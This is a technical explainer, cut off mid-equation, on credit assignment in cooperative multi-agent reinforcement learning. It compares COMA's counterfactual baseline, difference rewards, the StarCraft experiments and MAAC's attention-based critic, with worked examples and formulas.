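# COMA and MAAC: centralised critics and credit assignment in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

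## The credit problem when a team shares one reward

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to act as a team. Each agent chooses its own actions, but the whole team receives a single number as its reward, and training adjusts the agents' behaviour to increase it. The setup fits self-driving vehicles in traffic, packet routing in a network, units in a strategy game and, more recently, groups of language models that write code together. Its characteristic difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent's action contributed to the shared reward.

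COMA and MAAC both try to address that difficulty. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) proposed COMA, which judges an agent's action by comparing it with the other actions that agent could have taken. *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal and Sha, 2019; first version 2018) described MAAC, which keeps the comparison and adds attention, a learned weighting of how much each other agent's information contributes to the estimate of an action's value.

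### The task

The standard formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) defines it roughly as follows. The world is in some state $s$. At each step, every agent $i$ simultaneously picks an action $a_i$, and these form the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The joint action moves the world to a new state, with some randomness, and produces one reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ for the whole team. Each agent then receives a private observation $o_i$, which usually reveals only part of the state.

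No agent observes $s$ directly, so each one does best to remember its history $h_i$, which is what it has observed and done so far. An agent's policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action after a given history. The aim is to find the set of policies with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$. Solving the problem exactly is impractical at any interesting size. The time needed grows polynomially with the size of the problem for a single agent that sees the full state, whereas for a Dec-POMDP it is essentially doubly exponential in the worst case. Practical methods therefore look only for policies that small changes cannot improve.

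Foerster and colleagues trained COMA on StarCraft battles in which each agent controls one unit in a team of three to five and observes only what lies within firing range. Every agent receives the same reward, which is the damage the team deals minus half the damage it takes, plus 10 points for each kill and, for a victory, 200 points plus the team's remaining health. If two marines kill an enemy while a third wanders off, all three get the 10 points, and the learning rule makes the third slightly more likely to wander off next time.

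Foerster and colleagues object to rewarding each agent separately because individual rewards are often unavailable and, where they exist, often fail to encourage an agent to sacrifice itself for the team. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) still works on the reward, keeping the learning algorithm fixed and revising the program that computes the rewards. COMA and MAAC leave the reward as it is and change how the agents learn from it.

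A shared reward obscures an agent's contribution more when the team is larger and when the other agents explore more. Suppose 101 agents play a one-round game in which each picks 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip, and the reward is the number of ones. Picking 1 instead of 0 always adds exactly 1 to the reward. But the other 100 agents' choices give the reward a standard deviation of 5, so an agent can tell almost nothing from one round about whether its own choice helped. With three agents, the standard deviation from the teammates' choices would be only 0.7. The coin flips stand in for exploration, which the team needs because an agent can't learn the value of an action it never tries.

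### Actors, critics and baselines

Policy gradient methods improve a policy directly, by nudging its parameters $\theta_i$ (typically the weights of a neural network) in the direction that raises the expected return. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, the update for agent $i$ after one step is proportional to

$$G \, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i),$$

where $G$ is the return from that step onwards. The gradient term points in the direction that makes the action just taken more probable, and $G$ sets how far to move. An action that tends to precede high returns gets larger pushes than its alternatives, and over many episodes its probability rises.

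This also works when $G$ is the whole team's return. Since the agents act independently given their histories, the joint policy is the product of the individual policies, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Each agent's update is therefore its own component of the gradient of the joint policy. Amato credits the result to Peshkin and colleagues, who showed in 2000 that agents learning simultaneously from the same episodes jointly follow the gradient of the team's objective to a local optimum. Updates from a shared reward therefore point in the right direction on average, but their variance around that average is a problem.

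If each agent in the coin game has one adjustable parameter, the log-odds of picking 1, its average REINFORCE update is 0.25, which is in the right direction. But a single update has a standard deviation of about 25, a hundred times the average. Most of this variation arises because the reward stays near 50.5 whatever the agent does, so every action is strongly reinforced. Subtracting 50.5 from the reward before computing the update reduces the standard deviation to 2.5 and leaves the average at 0.25.

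The number subtracted is a baseline, $b$, and it leaves the average update unchanged as long as it does not depend on the agent's own action. The proof takes two lines. The baseline's average contribution to the update, apart from its sign, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a_i \sim \pi_i}\big[\, b \, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \big] = b \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

$$= b \sum_{a_i} \nabla \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) = b \, \nabla \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) = b \, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

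In the first line, $b$ comes out of the sum because it is the same for every action. The second line uses the identity $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$ and the fact that the probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

The proof still holds if $b$ depends on the teammates' current actions, because once those actions are given, agent $i$ still draws its own action from $\pi_i$ alone. Foerster and colleagues prove this version, and COMA depends on it. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) needs only the narrower case, in which the baseline is fixed before any agent acts.

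REINFORCE can't compute $G$ until the episode ends, and randomness in every later step affects its value. Actor-critic methods replace $G$ with a learned estimate. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second network that predicts future reward and is used only to train the actor. The critic may estimate a Q-value, $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$, the expected future reward when the agents have histories $\mathbf{h}$ and take joint action $\mathbf{a}$. Or it may estimate only $V(\mathbf{h})$, the average of those Q-values over the actions the current policies would choose. The advantage is the Q-value minus a baseline. With $V$ as the baseline, a positive advantage means that the joint action did better than the team's usual behaviour in that situation.

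A critic that estimates only $V$ can still be used to estimate the advantage, through the temporal-difference error $r + \gamma V(\mathbf{h}') - V(\mathbf{h})$, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of future reward, minus the earlier estimate. This equals the advantage on average if the critic is accurate, but it may not if the critic is inaccurate. The two-line proof doesn't rule out this discrepancy, because it covers only the baseline, not errors in the estimate of future reward.

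### Training together, acting apart

The two obvious ways to train a team both have serious drawbacks. Treating the team as one agent makes the number of joint actions grow exponentially with the number of agents (five agents with ten actions each have 100,000) and requires constant communication after training. Letting each agent learn alone, with a critic that receives only its own history, ignores information that is often available, since most training happens in a simulator where the software has access to everything.

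COMA and MAAC both adopt the compromise of centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a centralised critic receives information about all the agents, while each actor receives only its own history or observations. Each actor can therefore run on its own after training, without the critic. Amato notes that nobody seems to have formally defined this arrangement, and counts as centralised training any use of information or coordination that will be unavailable at execution. Although the critic has extra information, it still estimates how well these decentralised policies will do, not how well a centrally controlled team could do.

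COMA's critic uses the true state of the world where it is available, but Amato argues that a critic given the state instead of the agents' histories is biased whenever the agents observe only part of the state. In one example, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and agents can listen for it, imperfectly, or open a door. A critic that uses only the state has just two values, one for each position of the tiger. Listening changes neither value, so the agents learn to open a door without listening. Giving the critic both the state and the histories removes the bias. The bias may do little harm in tasks where agents can observe nearly everything.

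COMA and MAAC also differ in which experience they learn from. COMA is on-policy, so it updates the actors and the critic from games played with the current policies and then needs new games. MAAC is off-policy, so it stores past experience in a replay buffer and reuses it. Reuse gets more learning out of each game, but the stored actions may come from policies that teammates no longer follow. Iqbal and Sha address this by taking stored observations and redrawing every agent's action from its current policy when they update the actors. Any comparison of the two methods at an equal number of game steps partly measures the effect of reusing experience.

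Nearly the whole field uses parameter sharing, which means training one network on every agent's data instead of a separate network for each agent. The agents still behave differently because they receive different observations and usually an identifying number. Foerster and colleagues share a single actor and a single critic this way. Iqbal and Sha share parameters among the critics, arguing that predicting several agents' returns is one regression problem with related targets, even when the agents have different rewards.

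### Credit among agents, credit over time, and moving teammates

The term "credit assignment" can conflate problems that have different causes and solutions. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), a standard textbook, lists assigning credit among agents and the instability of learning alongside other learners as separate challenges. A third problem, assigning credit over time, arises even when an agent works alone.

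Assigning credit among agents means working out whose action at a given step made the difference, as in the coin game, while assigning credit over time means working out which step did. Chen and colleagues point out that when a team of language models works through many turns and gets a reward only at the end, it is hard to know which message or inference helped. A critic helps by estimating value at every turn, so that a late reward gradually raises the estimates for the turns that lead up to it.

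The instability, called non-stationarity, arises because teammates are part of each agent's environment and keep changing as they learn. An action that worked a thousand episodes ago may fail now because a partner behaves differently. Standard learning algorithms assume that the environment's rules stay fixed. A critic that takes everyone's actions as input partly restores this condition, because the immediate consequences of a given joint action stay the same when teammates' policies change. The action's longer-run value still depends on what teammates do later.

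*Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of training teams of language models on writing, coding and Minecraft tasks: with no critic, with a separate critic for each agent's own history, and with one centralised critic. On short writing tasks with frequent rewards, the three performed about equally. On coding tasks with sparse rewards and long Minecraft tasks, the centralised critic did best; training without a critic needed far more samples, and the separate critics had difficulty converging. The centralised critic gave every agent the same advantage, so its lead must have come from better credit assignment over time and steadier estimates. A high score for a centralised critic is therefore not, by itself, evidence that dividing credit among agents is worthwhile.

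### Which MAAC?

The same experiment uses the acronym MAAC, which means different things in different papers. Iqbal and Sha's MAAC stands for Multi-Actor-Attention-Critic. Liu and colleagues use "MAAC" for multi-agent actor-critic methods in general, which would include COMA. Chen and colleagues use it for one such method, a plain centralised critic with a single advantage for the whole team, and report that their own method beats it. That result doesn't apply to Iqbal and Sha's method, which has an attention mechanism and a separate advantage for each agent. The similarly named MAA2C is another method, which also gives all agents a shared advantage. From here on, MAAC refers only to Iqbal and Sha's method.

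### Three views of what the team needs

With an exact critic, all the approaches discussed here produce the same update on average. They differ in where the remaining noise and error come from and how much extra work is justified to remove them.

COMA computes a separate baseline for each agent, which is the expected Q-value when that agent's action is redrawn from its policy and all other actions stay fixed. The idea comes from difference rewards, an older method that compares the team's reward with what it would have been if one agent had acted differently. In the coin game, this baseline would reduce the standard deviation of the update from 2.5 to zero if the critic were exact, because the teammates' coins would cancel out. In practice, the critic has to be learned, and its errors do not cancel out completely.

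In MAAC, Iqbal and Sha accept the comparison and place the bottleneck in the critic. As teams grow, most of what the other agents observe and do is irrelevant to any one agent at a given moment, and a critic that takes in all of it must learn which parts matter. Their example is a football defender, who needs to watch the nearby attackers and the player with the ball but rarely the opposing goalkeeper. If they are right, attention should help most in large teams where the relevant teammates keep changing.

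Another view is that one shared advantage is enough. In the coin game, averaging the update over a hundred rounds reduces the noise to the size of the signal, and averaging over ten thousand reduces it to a tenth of that. When simulation is fast, a simple critic with plenty of data may work better than a more complex critic that is harder to learn. Amato reports that COMA, though very influential, is no longer widely used, and that the most popular centralised-critic methods are forms of MAPPO, which gives all agents the same advantage. With language models, where each attempt takes a lot of compute, some researchers have returned to assigning credit more finely. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) turns the joint reward into a separate signal for each role, and *CASI* (2026), a method for agents that search for information, keeps the shared advantage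 and adds a correction for each action.

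## How COMA compares an agent's action with its alternatives

### Difference rewards

The comparison COMA makes is about fifteen years older than COMA. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, looked for payoffs that would lead many separate learning programs, each pursuing its own payoff, to a good result for the group. If every agent's payoff is the group's result, no agent can gain at the group's expense, but in a large group each agent faces the noise problem of the coin game. Wolpert and Tumer liken this to stock options, which give every employee a reason to help the company but tend to work better in small companies, where employees can more easily see how their work affects the share price.

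A difference reward keeps the interests aligned and removes much of the noise. It is the group's reward minus what that reward would have been if the agent had taken some fixed default action:

$$D_i = R(s, \mathbf{a}) - R(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i)),$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except agent $i$, and $c_i$ is the default action. Agent $i$'s action has no effect on the second term, so any change of action that raises $D_i$ raises the group's reward by the same amount. Meanwhile, much of the teammates' influence appears in both terms and cancels. Wolpert and Tumer called their version the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees how his town would have turned out without him.

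The designer has to choose the default action. Suppose two agents can each lift one end of a heavy box, and the team earns 10 points if both lift and nothing otherwise. When both lift, each agent's difference reward is 10 − 0 = 10 if the default is to do nothing, and 10 − 10 = 0 if the default is to lift. Under either default, lifting earns an agent 10 points more than not lifting whenever its partner lifts, so the ranking of the actions is the same.

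In larger groups, a poor default reintroduces noise. Wolpert and Tumer tested three defaults in a game where players choose which nights of the week to visit a bar that is boring when too few people come and unpleasant when too many do. When each player chose one night, a default that spread the visit evenly over all seven nights quickly led the group to the best possible attendance, and a default of staying at home did quite well. A default of attending every night did poorly in games where players went out only a few nights a week. The best default was not a move players could make, which suggests it would be hard to guess.

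The counterfactual reward must also be computed or estimated. In *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*, Tumer and Agogino (2007) assigned agents to points on flight routes, where each agent set the distance that approaching aircraft must keep from one another. Personalised rewards based on counterfactuals reduced congestion by up to 45% compared with giving every agent the system's overall score. But testing a different setting meant running an air traffic simulator again, which took seconds each time, so Tumer and Agogino also developed estimates that needed less computation. Each agent needs its own counterfactual run, so the number of runs grows with the team. According to Foerster and colleagues, these runs are impossible in StarCraft because nobody can restore the game to an exact earlier state and replay it with one action changed.

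### The aristocrat utility

Wolpert and Tumer also derived a difference reward that has no default action. Their aristocrat utility subtracts the average reward over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take each one:

$$R(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, R(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i')).$$

They showed that, under fairly mild approximations, no other difference reward is less sensitive to teammates' actions relative to the agent's own. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert assigned one agent to each of up to 1,000 faulty measuring devices and had the agents pick a subset whose errors averaged out. Agents rewarded with the group's result had difficulty learning. Agents rewarded with the aristocrat utility did best, and with 1,000 devices they beat a simple search by a factor of up to twenty.

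The aristocrat utility is difficult to use because it depends on the agent's own action probabilities, which change as the agent learns. Suppose B always lifts the box and A lifts half the time. When A lifts, its aristocrat utility is 10 − 5 = 5. Once A has learned to lift nine times out of ten, the same action in the same situation has a utility of 10 − 9 = 1. If A keeps a running estimate of each action's utility, as many learning algorithms do, that estimate now mixes values of 5 and 1. Wolpert and Tumer called this a self-consistency problem. They mentioned that ways around it exist but usually found it easier to go back to a fixed default.

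### The counterfactual advantage

COMA applies the same formula to the critic's Q-values instead of to the reward. For agent $i$, the advantage is

$$A_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i')).$$

The first term is the critic's estimate for the joint action the team took. The sum is the counterfactual baseline, which averages the critic's estimates over every action $a_i'$ available to agent $i$, weighted by the agent's own probability of choosing each one, with the teammates' actions held fixed. If the advantage is positive, the critic's estimate for the action agent $i$ took is higher than this average, and the update makes that action more likely.

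This removes all three obstacles. The critic's estimates replace the extra simulations, and the average over the agent's own policy replaces the default action. The self-consistency problem disappears because COMA uses the advantage only to weight a policy gradient update, not as a payoff to estimate and maximise. The baseline contributes nothing to that update on average, whatever the current policy is. When A's advantage for lifting falls from 5 to 1, the next update is smaller but still makes lifting more likely.

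Q-values also include an action's later effects, whereas a difference reward at a single step measures only the immediate effect. If a StarCraft unit moves to a better firing position, the team earns nothing for the move, but the Q-value should go up because the unit will do more damage later. COMA holds the teammates' actions fixed only for the current step. The Q-value is the expected return if every agent follows its current policy after that, so it includes how teammates would react to agent $i$'s action.

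Amato describes COMA as computing a difference reward from a learned critic instead of a model of the environment. The accuracy of the advantage therefore depends on the critic. If the critic overestimates all of an agent's actions by the same amount, the error appears in both terms and cancels, but any overestimate of one action relative to the others stays in the advantage.

### Two agents lift a box

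In the box example, suppose A lifts with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.8. They both lift 40% of the time, so the team's average reward is 4 points. A method with a shared advantage subtracts this average from the reward and gives both agents the result. With an exact critic, the four possible outcomes produce these advantages:

| Outcome | Probability | Shared advantage, each agent | COMA, agent A | COMA, agent B |
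|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lift | 0.4 | +6 | +5 | +2 |
| Only A lifts | 0.1 | −4 | 0 | −8 |
| Only B lifts | 0.4 | −4 | −5 | 0 |
| Neither lifts | 0.1 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

When both agents lift, the shared advantage is 10 − 4 = +6 for each. COMA computes A's baseline by keeping B's lift fixed and averaging over A's two actions. A lifts half the time, for 10 points, and doesn't lift the other half, for 0, so its baseline is 5 and its advantage is +5. B lifts 80% of the time, so with A's lift fixed, its baseline is 0.8 × 10 = 8 and its advantage is only +2. B's advantage is smaller because it already lifts more often than A, so lifting improves less on its average result.

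When only A lifts, the shared advantage is −4 for both agents, so the update makes A less likely to lift, even though lifting was the right action. COMA gives A an advantage of 0, because the team would have earned nothing whatever A did. B's baseline is still 8 because A lifted, but the team's reward was 0, so B's advantage is −8 and the update corrects only B, the agent that caused the failure.

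COMA's advantages look less helpful when neither agent lifts. Neither agent could have changed the result alone, so both advantages are 0 and neither policy changes. The shared advantage of −4 makes both agents less likely to do nothing, and the team happens to need that change. COMA varies only one agent's action at a time, so its advantages give no learning signal when only a joint change could have fixed the failure.

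The two methods give the same average update over all four outcomes, as expected with an exact critic. If each agent's only parameter is its log-odds of lifting, the average update is 2 for A and 0.8 for B.

### A critic with one output per action

The counterfactual baseline needs a Q-value for every action an agent could have taken. An ordinary network for joint actions would have one output for each combination of the team's actions, or $|U|^n$ outputs for $n$ agents with $|U|$ actions each. Training would rarely or never update most of these outputs.

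Foerster and colleagues avoid this by moving the teammates' actions from the critic's output to its input. The critic receives the state of the game, agent $i$'s observation and identifying number, and the actions the other agents took. It has $|U|$ outputs, one Q-value for each action open to agent $i$. Five agents with ten actions each therefore require ten outputs instead of 100,000. One forward pass is enough to compute the advantage, because the outputs include the Q-value of the action agent $i$ took, and the baseline is the average of all the outputs, weighted by the probabilities from agent $i$'s actor. All the agents use the same critic, so it can process their inputs in one batch. The input still grows with the team, but only in proportion to the number of agents and actions.

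The critic learns by temporal-difference learning, in which later estimates help to correct earlier ones. One possible target for the estimate at step $t$ is the actual reward over the next $n$ steps plus the critic's own estimate of what follows:

$$G_t^{(n)} = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n} + \gamma^n Q(s_{t+n}, \mathbf{a}_{t+n}).$$

A small $n$ relies heavily on an estimate that may be wrong. A large $n$ relies on real rewards, which are noisier because they depend on many random events. The method that Foerster and colleagues use, TD($\lambda$), mixes all the lengths:

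$$y_t = (1 - \lambda) \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \lambda^{n-1} G_t^{(n)}.$$

Training then adjusts the critic's parameters to reduce the squared difference between $y_t$ and the critic's estimate. Foerster and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.8, which puts 20% of the weight on the one-step target, 16% on the two-step target, and progressively less on longer ones. Training was more sensitive to $\lambda$ than to any other setting, and 0.8 worked best for both COMA and the methods they compared it with. The estimates used in the targets come from a target network, a copy of the critic that is updated only every 150 training steps, so the targets don't shift with every update to the critic.

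Even so, the critic is the hardest part of COMA to train. In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) argue that Q-values are hard to learn because the targets include the critic's own changing estimates and depend on every agent's actions. They propose applying the aristocrat formula to the reward at each step and adding up the results. Where the reward function is unknown, they train a network to predict it. This network has to cover as many input combinations as COMA's critic, but its targets are rewards the team received, which don't change as the network learns. In their experiments, this approach did better than other multi-agent policy gradient methods, especially with more agents. Their agents observed the full state, so the results are weaker evidence for games like StarCraft, where each agent's view is restricted.

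The critic also needs experience of the alternatives. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) points out that COMA's baseline assumes the agent has tried each action often enough in a given state. If the agent almost never takes an action in that state, the network mostly extrapolates its Q-value from other situations. The action's low probability gives it little weight in the baseline, but when the agent does try it, the extrapolated value determines the size and direction of the update. An agent cannot try every action when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. For continuous actions, Foerster and colleagues suggest estimating the baseline's average over actions from random samples, or choosing a form of policy and critic that gives an exact formula for it.

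In some newer applications, running the alternative is practical. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, work with teams of language models that communicate only through text. If the record of a run contains everything that later agents will read, a program can replace any message and let the rest of the team finish the task from there. Their method, C3, does this several times for each alternative message and compares the average rewards. In a two-agent team, they ranked alternative messages by C3's estimates, using four runs for each, and compared the ranking with one from 16 separate runs. The rank correlation was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two such 16-run rankings. A critic trained on the same runs reached 0.29.

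That is a poor result for the critic, though it had to evaluate whole messages, which vary far more than the moves in a StarCraft battle. C3 also depends on a complete record, because going back to an earlier message doesn't restore the situation if an agent has changed something in the outside world that the text doesn't capture. COMA's reason for predicting counterfactuals still holds for robots and most games, but it is weaker for software agents that work entirely in text.

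### What the convergence lemma guarantees

Foerster and colleagues prove that COMA's updates lead to a locally optimal policy. If $J$ is the team's expected return and $k$ counts the updates, their lemma states that, with probability 1,

$$\liminf_{k \to \infty} \lVert \nabla J \rVert = 0.$$

As training continues, the gradient of the team's return repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero. The proof starts from the fact that the counterfactual baseline, like any baseline independent of the agent's own action, contributes nothing to the average update. The remaining terms, summed over the agents, give the gradient of the logarithm of the joint policy, multiplied by the Q-value. This is the standard update for a single actor-critic learner that chooses joint actions, and Konda and Tsitsiklis had already proved in 2000 that such a learner converges.

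COMA inherits the assumptions of that earlier proof:

- The policy must be differentiable, so that small changes in the parameters make small changes in the probabilities.
- Both networks must learn slowly, and the actor sufficiently more slowly than the critic, so that the critic can keep up with the policy it evaluates.
- The critic must be "compatible" with the actor. Roughly, it has to be a linear function of the gradients of the log-policy, so that its remaining errors don't tilt the update.
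- The critic must learn by TD(1), which uses actual rewards to the end of the episode.

The StarCraft agents did not meet these conditions, because their critic was a general neural network trained with $\lambda = 0.8$. The lemma describes an idealised version of the algorithm, as convergence results in deep reinforcement learning usually do. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) also object that the argument holds only when the agents observe the full state.

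Even when its assumptions hold, the lemma guarantees only a local optimum, which may be a bad one. If an agent lost a point for lifting the box alone, two agents that never lifted would be at a local optimum, because neither could gain by starting to lift while the other did nothing. The lemma also gives no reason to prefer the counterfactual baseline. The baseline drops out in the first step of the proof, so the same argument would cover a critic with a shared baseline or with none. The proof shows that the baseline does not change the average update, but experiments are needed to show whether it helps.

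### The 2017 StarCraft experiment

COMA is no longer widely used, so its StarCraft experiment is now mainly of interest for how it tested the parts of the method separately. Foerster and colleagues used four maps, each with identical teams on both sides: three marines (3m), five marines (5m), five flying units called wraiths (5w), or two long-range dragoons with three close-range zealots (2d_3z). The game's built-in AI controlled the enemy with reasonable but imperfect hand-written rules.

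Earlier work on StarCraft had mostly used one controller that saw the whole map. Restricting each unit's view to its firing range made the task harder. Units could no longer use the game's attack command to find and approach a distant enemy. They also couldn't tell whether an enemy that had disappeared was dead or out of range, and an order to attack such an enemy did nothing. A simple hand-written strategy, in which units ran forward and attacked one enemy at a time, won 98% of battles on 5m with a full view and 66% with the restricted one.

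They compared COMA with four simpler methods, all of which used the same design and training scheme for the actors:

- **IAC-V** gives the critic only what the agent itself has observed and done. The critic estimates a single value for the situation, and the temporal-difference error serves as the advantage.
- **IAC-Q** uses the same limited information but estimates a Q-value for each of the agent's own actions, and subtracts their average.
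- **Central-V** gives the critic the full state and estimates a single value. Every agent's update uses the same temporal-difference error.
- **Central-QV** gives the critic the full state and learns both Q-values for joint actions and a separate state value, then subtracts one from the other. It differs from COMA only in the baseline.

Each method had 35 independent training runs on each map. Every 100 training episodes, Foerster and colleagues paused learning and had the agents play 200 battles. The table gives the average percentage of battles won at the end of training, with 95% confidence intervals for the learned methods.

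| Map | Hand-written strategy | IAC-V | IAC-Q | Central-V | Central-QV | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 35 | 47 ± 3 | 56 ± 6 | 83 ± 3 | 83 ± 5 | 87 ± 3 |
| 5m | 66 | 63 ± 2 | 58 ± 3 | 67 ± 5 | 71 ± 9 | 81 ± 5 |
| 5w | 70 | 18 ± 5 | 57 ± 5 | 65 ± 3 | 76 ± 1 | 82 ± 3 |
| 2d_3z | 63 | 27 ± 9 | 19 ± 21 | 36 ± 6 | 39 ± 5 | 47 ± 5 |

COMA had the highest average of the learned methods on every map. Foerster and colleagues took its lead over central-QV as a strong sign that the counterfactual baseline is crucial. The lead is consistent but not large: 4 points on 3m, 10 on 5m, 6 on 5w and 8 on 2d_3z. If the runs are independent, the lead is clearly larger than chance on 5w, probably larger than chance on 2d_3z, borderline on 5m and too small to distinguish from chance on 3m. The lead is largest on 5m, where Foerster and colleagues tuned the training settings they then used on the other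 maps.

Giving the critic the full state made a bigger difference. IAC-Q and central-QV both subtract a state value from a Q-value, but only central-QV has a centralised critic, and its win rate was 13 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on the map. Most of COMA's improvement over independent learning therefore came from the centralised critic, which shared-advantage methods also have.

The comparison with central-QV doesn't fully isolate the counterfactual idea either. COMA computes both the chosen action's value and the baseline from the same Q-values, so errors common to both cancel. Central-QV subtracts a separately learned state value from its Q-value, and the errors in the two estimates may differ. Some of the 4 to 10 point difference may therefore come from this cancellation rather than from holding the teammates' actions fixed. A fairer comparison would compute the shared baseline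 by averaging the same Q-values over all agents' actions, but this would require many more critic evaluations.

COMA also learned faster than central-V in most cases, and its training was steadier. Foerster and colleagues attribute the steadiness to the advantage shrinking towards zero as an agent's policy settles on one action. When the policy puts nearly all its probability on that action, the baseline nearly equals the action's Q-value, even if the critic is wrong. Central-V's temporal-difference error still fluctuates with the randomness of the battle and continues to disturb a policy that has already settled.

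On 2d_3z, COMA averaged 47%, well below the hand-written strategy's 63%, and even its best agents reached only 65%. Its best agents won 98% on 3m, 95% on 5m and 98% on 5w. Foerster and colleagues compared these best results with published scores for centralised controllers that had a full view and the more powerful attack commands. The strongest of those controllers won 100% on 5m, 74% on 5w and 90% on 2d_3z, though the one scored on 5w had been trained on a larger map, which probably put it at a disadvantage. COMA's agents were competitive on 5m and 5w while seeing much less, but the comparison uses only its best runs.

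Foerster and colleagues also tested whether dividing the critic into parts for individual agents would help with larger teams. They found that exploration limited scaling, not the centralised critic, because each agent has to find useful actions while its teammates are also acting partly at random. At the start of training, half of every agent's choices were uniformly random, and this share fell to 2% over 750 training episodes. At the initial rate, five agents all follow their learned policies in only about 3% of steps. The largest teams they tested had five units, however, so the finding may not hold for a critic that takes the actions of thirty teammates as input.

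## How MAAC's critic selects information about other agents

### The cost of joining every input together

COMA's critic takes the state and the teammates' actions as one long list of numbers. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) proposed MADDPG at about the same time, in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. MADDPG gives each agent its own critic, which takes a longer input made by joining every agent's observation and action end to end. Separate critics allow each agent to have its own reward, so the method also works for agents that compete. According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), few people still use MADDPG, but many later methods adopted its ideas, including the centralised critic.

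The total size of the critics' joined inputs grows with the square of the number of agents. Eight agents need eight critics with eight observations each, or 64 observation inputs, and thirty agents need 900. Iqbal and Sha contrast this with their own critic, whose input grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

Joined inputs also make it harder to learn which teammate matters. The first layer of an ordinary network has a fixed set of weights for each position in the input. If teammate 3 is always the relevant one, training can strengthen the weights for its position and weaken the rest. But the relevant teammate may change. In Rover-Tower, a task that Iqbal and Sha designed, four rovers cannot see their surroundings and depend on messages from four towers, which can see the rovers and their destinations. Each episode pairs rovers and towers at random, so a rover's critic may need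 information about tower 1 in one episode and tower 4 in the next. A network with joined inputs could learn to switch between towers in its later layers, but it would have to learn separately how to use the input from each one. MAAC's critic has a built-in mechanism for switching.

### From observations to a Q-value

To estimate $Q_i$, the Q-value for agent $i$, MAAC's critic goes through five steps:

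1. **Encoding.** A one-layer network turns each agent's observation and action into a vector, $e_j = g_j(o_j, a_j)$.
2. **Scoring.** A learned matrix $W_q$ turns agent $i$'s vector into a "query", and another, $W_k$, turns each teammate's vector into a "key". The score $s_{ij}$ is the dot product of the query and the key, scaled down according to their length. It is high when the two vectors point in similar directions.
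3. **Weighting.** The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: $w_{ij} = \exp(s_{ij}) / \sum_{k \neq i} \exp(s_{ik})$.
4. **Summing.** A third matrix, $V$, and a simple nonlinear function $h$ turn each teammate's vector into a "value", $v_j = h(V e_j)$. The critic adds these up using the weights: $x_i = \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} v_j$.
5. **Output.** A two-layer network combines agent $i$'s own vector with the weighted sum to give $Q_i = f_i(e_i, x_i)$.

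Suppose agent $i$ has three teammates with attention scores of 2, 0 and 0. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$, the first teammate's weight is $7.39 / 9.39 \approx 0.79$, and the other two get about 0.11 each. Under uniform attention, which Iqbal and Sha used as a comparison, each teammate would get one third. If only the first teammate's information is useful, uniform attention gives it less than half the weight that the learned attention does.

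The same scores have less effect in a larger team. With thirty teammates, one score of 2 and twenty-nine of 0 give the relevant teammate a weight of only 0.20. This is still six times the uniform share, but the teammate's score would have to rise to about 4.7 to bring the weight back to 0.79. The critic therefore has to learn larger differences between scores as the team grows.

One set of weights may not be enough. A football defender, for example, needs to watch both the nearest attacker and the player with the ball. MAAC therefore runs steps 2 to 4 several times in parallel, using separate matrices for each run. Each run is called a head and can favour different teammates. Iqbal and Sha used four heads and joined their four sums into one vector, whose length doesn't depend on the number of agents. The number of scores still grows with the square of the team size, because the critic compares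 every agent with every other, but each comparison takes little compute and all comparisons within a head use the same matrices.

### Training the critics together

All the agents' critics use the same $W_q$, $W_k$ and $V$, though each agent has its own encoder and output network. Iqbal and Sha train them together by minimising one loss, the sum of the agents' squared prediction errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_i(o, a) - y_i)^2\big], \qquad y_i = r_i + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\bar{Q}_i(o', a') - \alpha \log \bar{\pi}_i(a_i' \mid o_i')\big].$$

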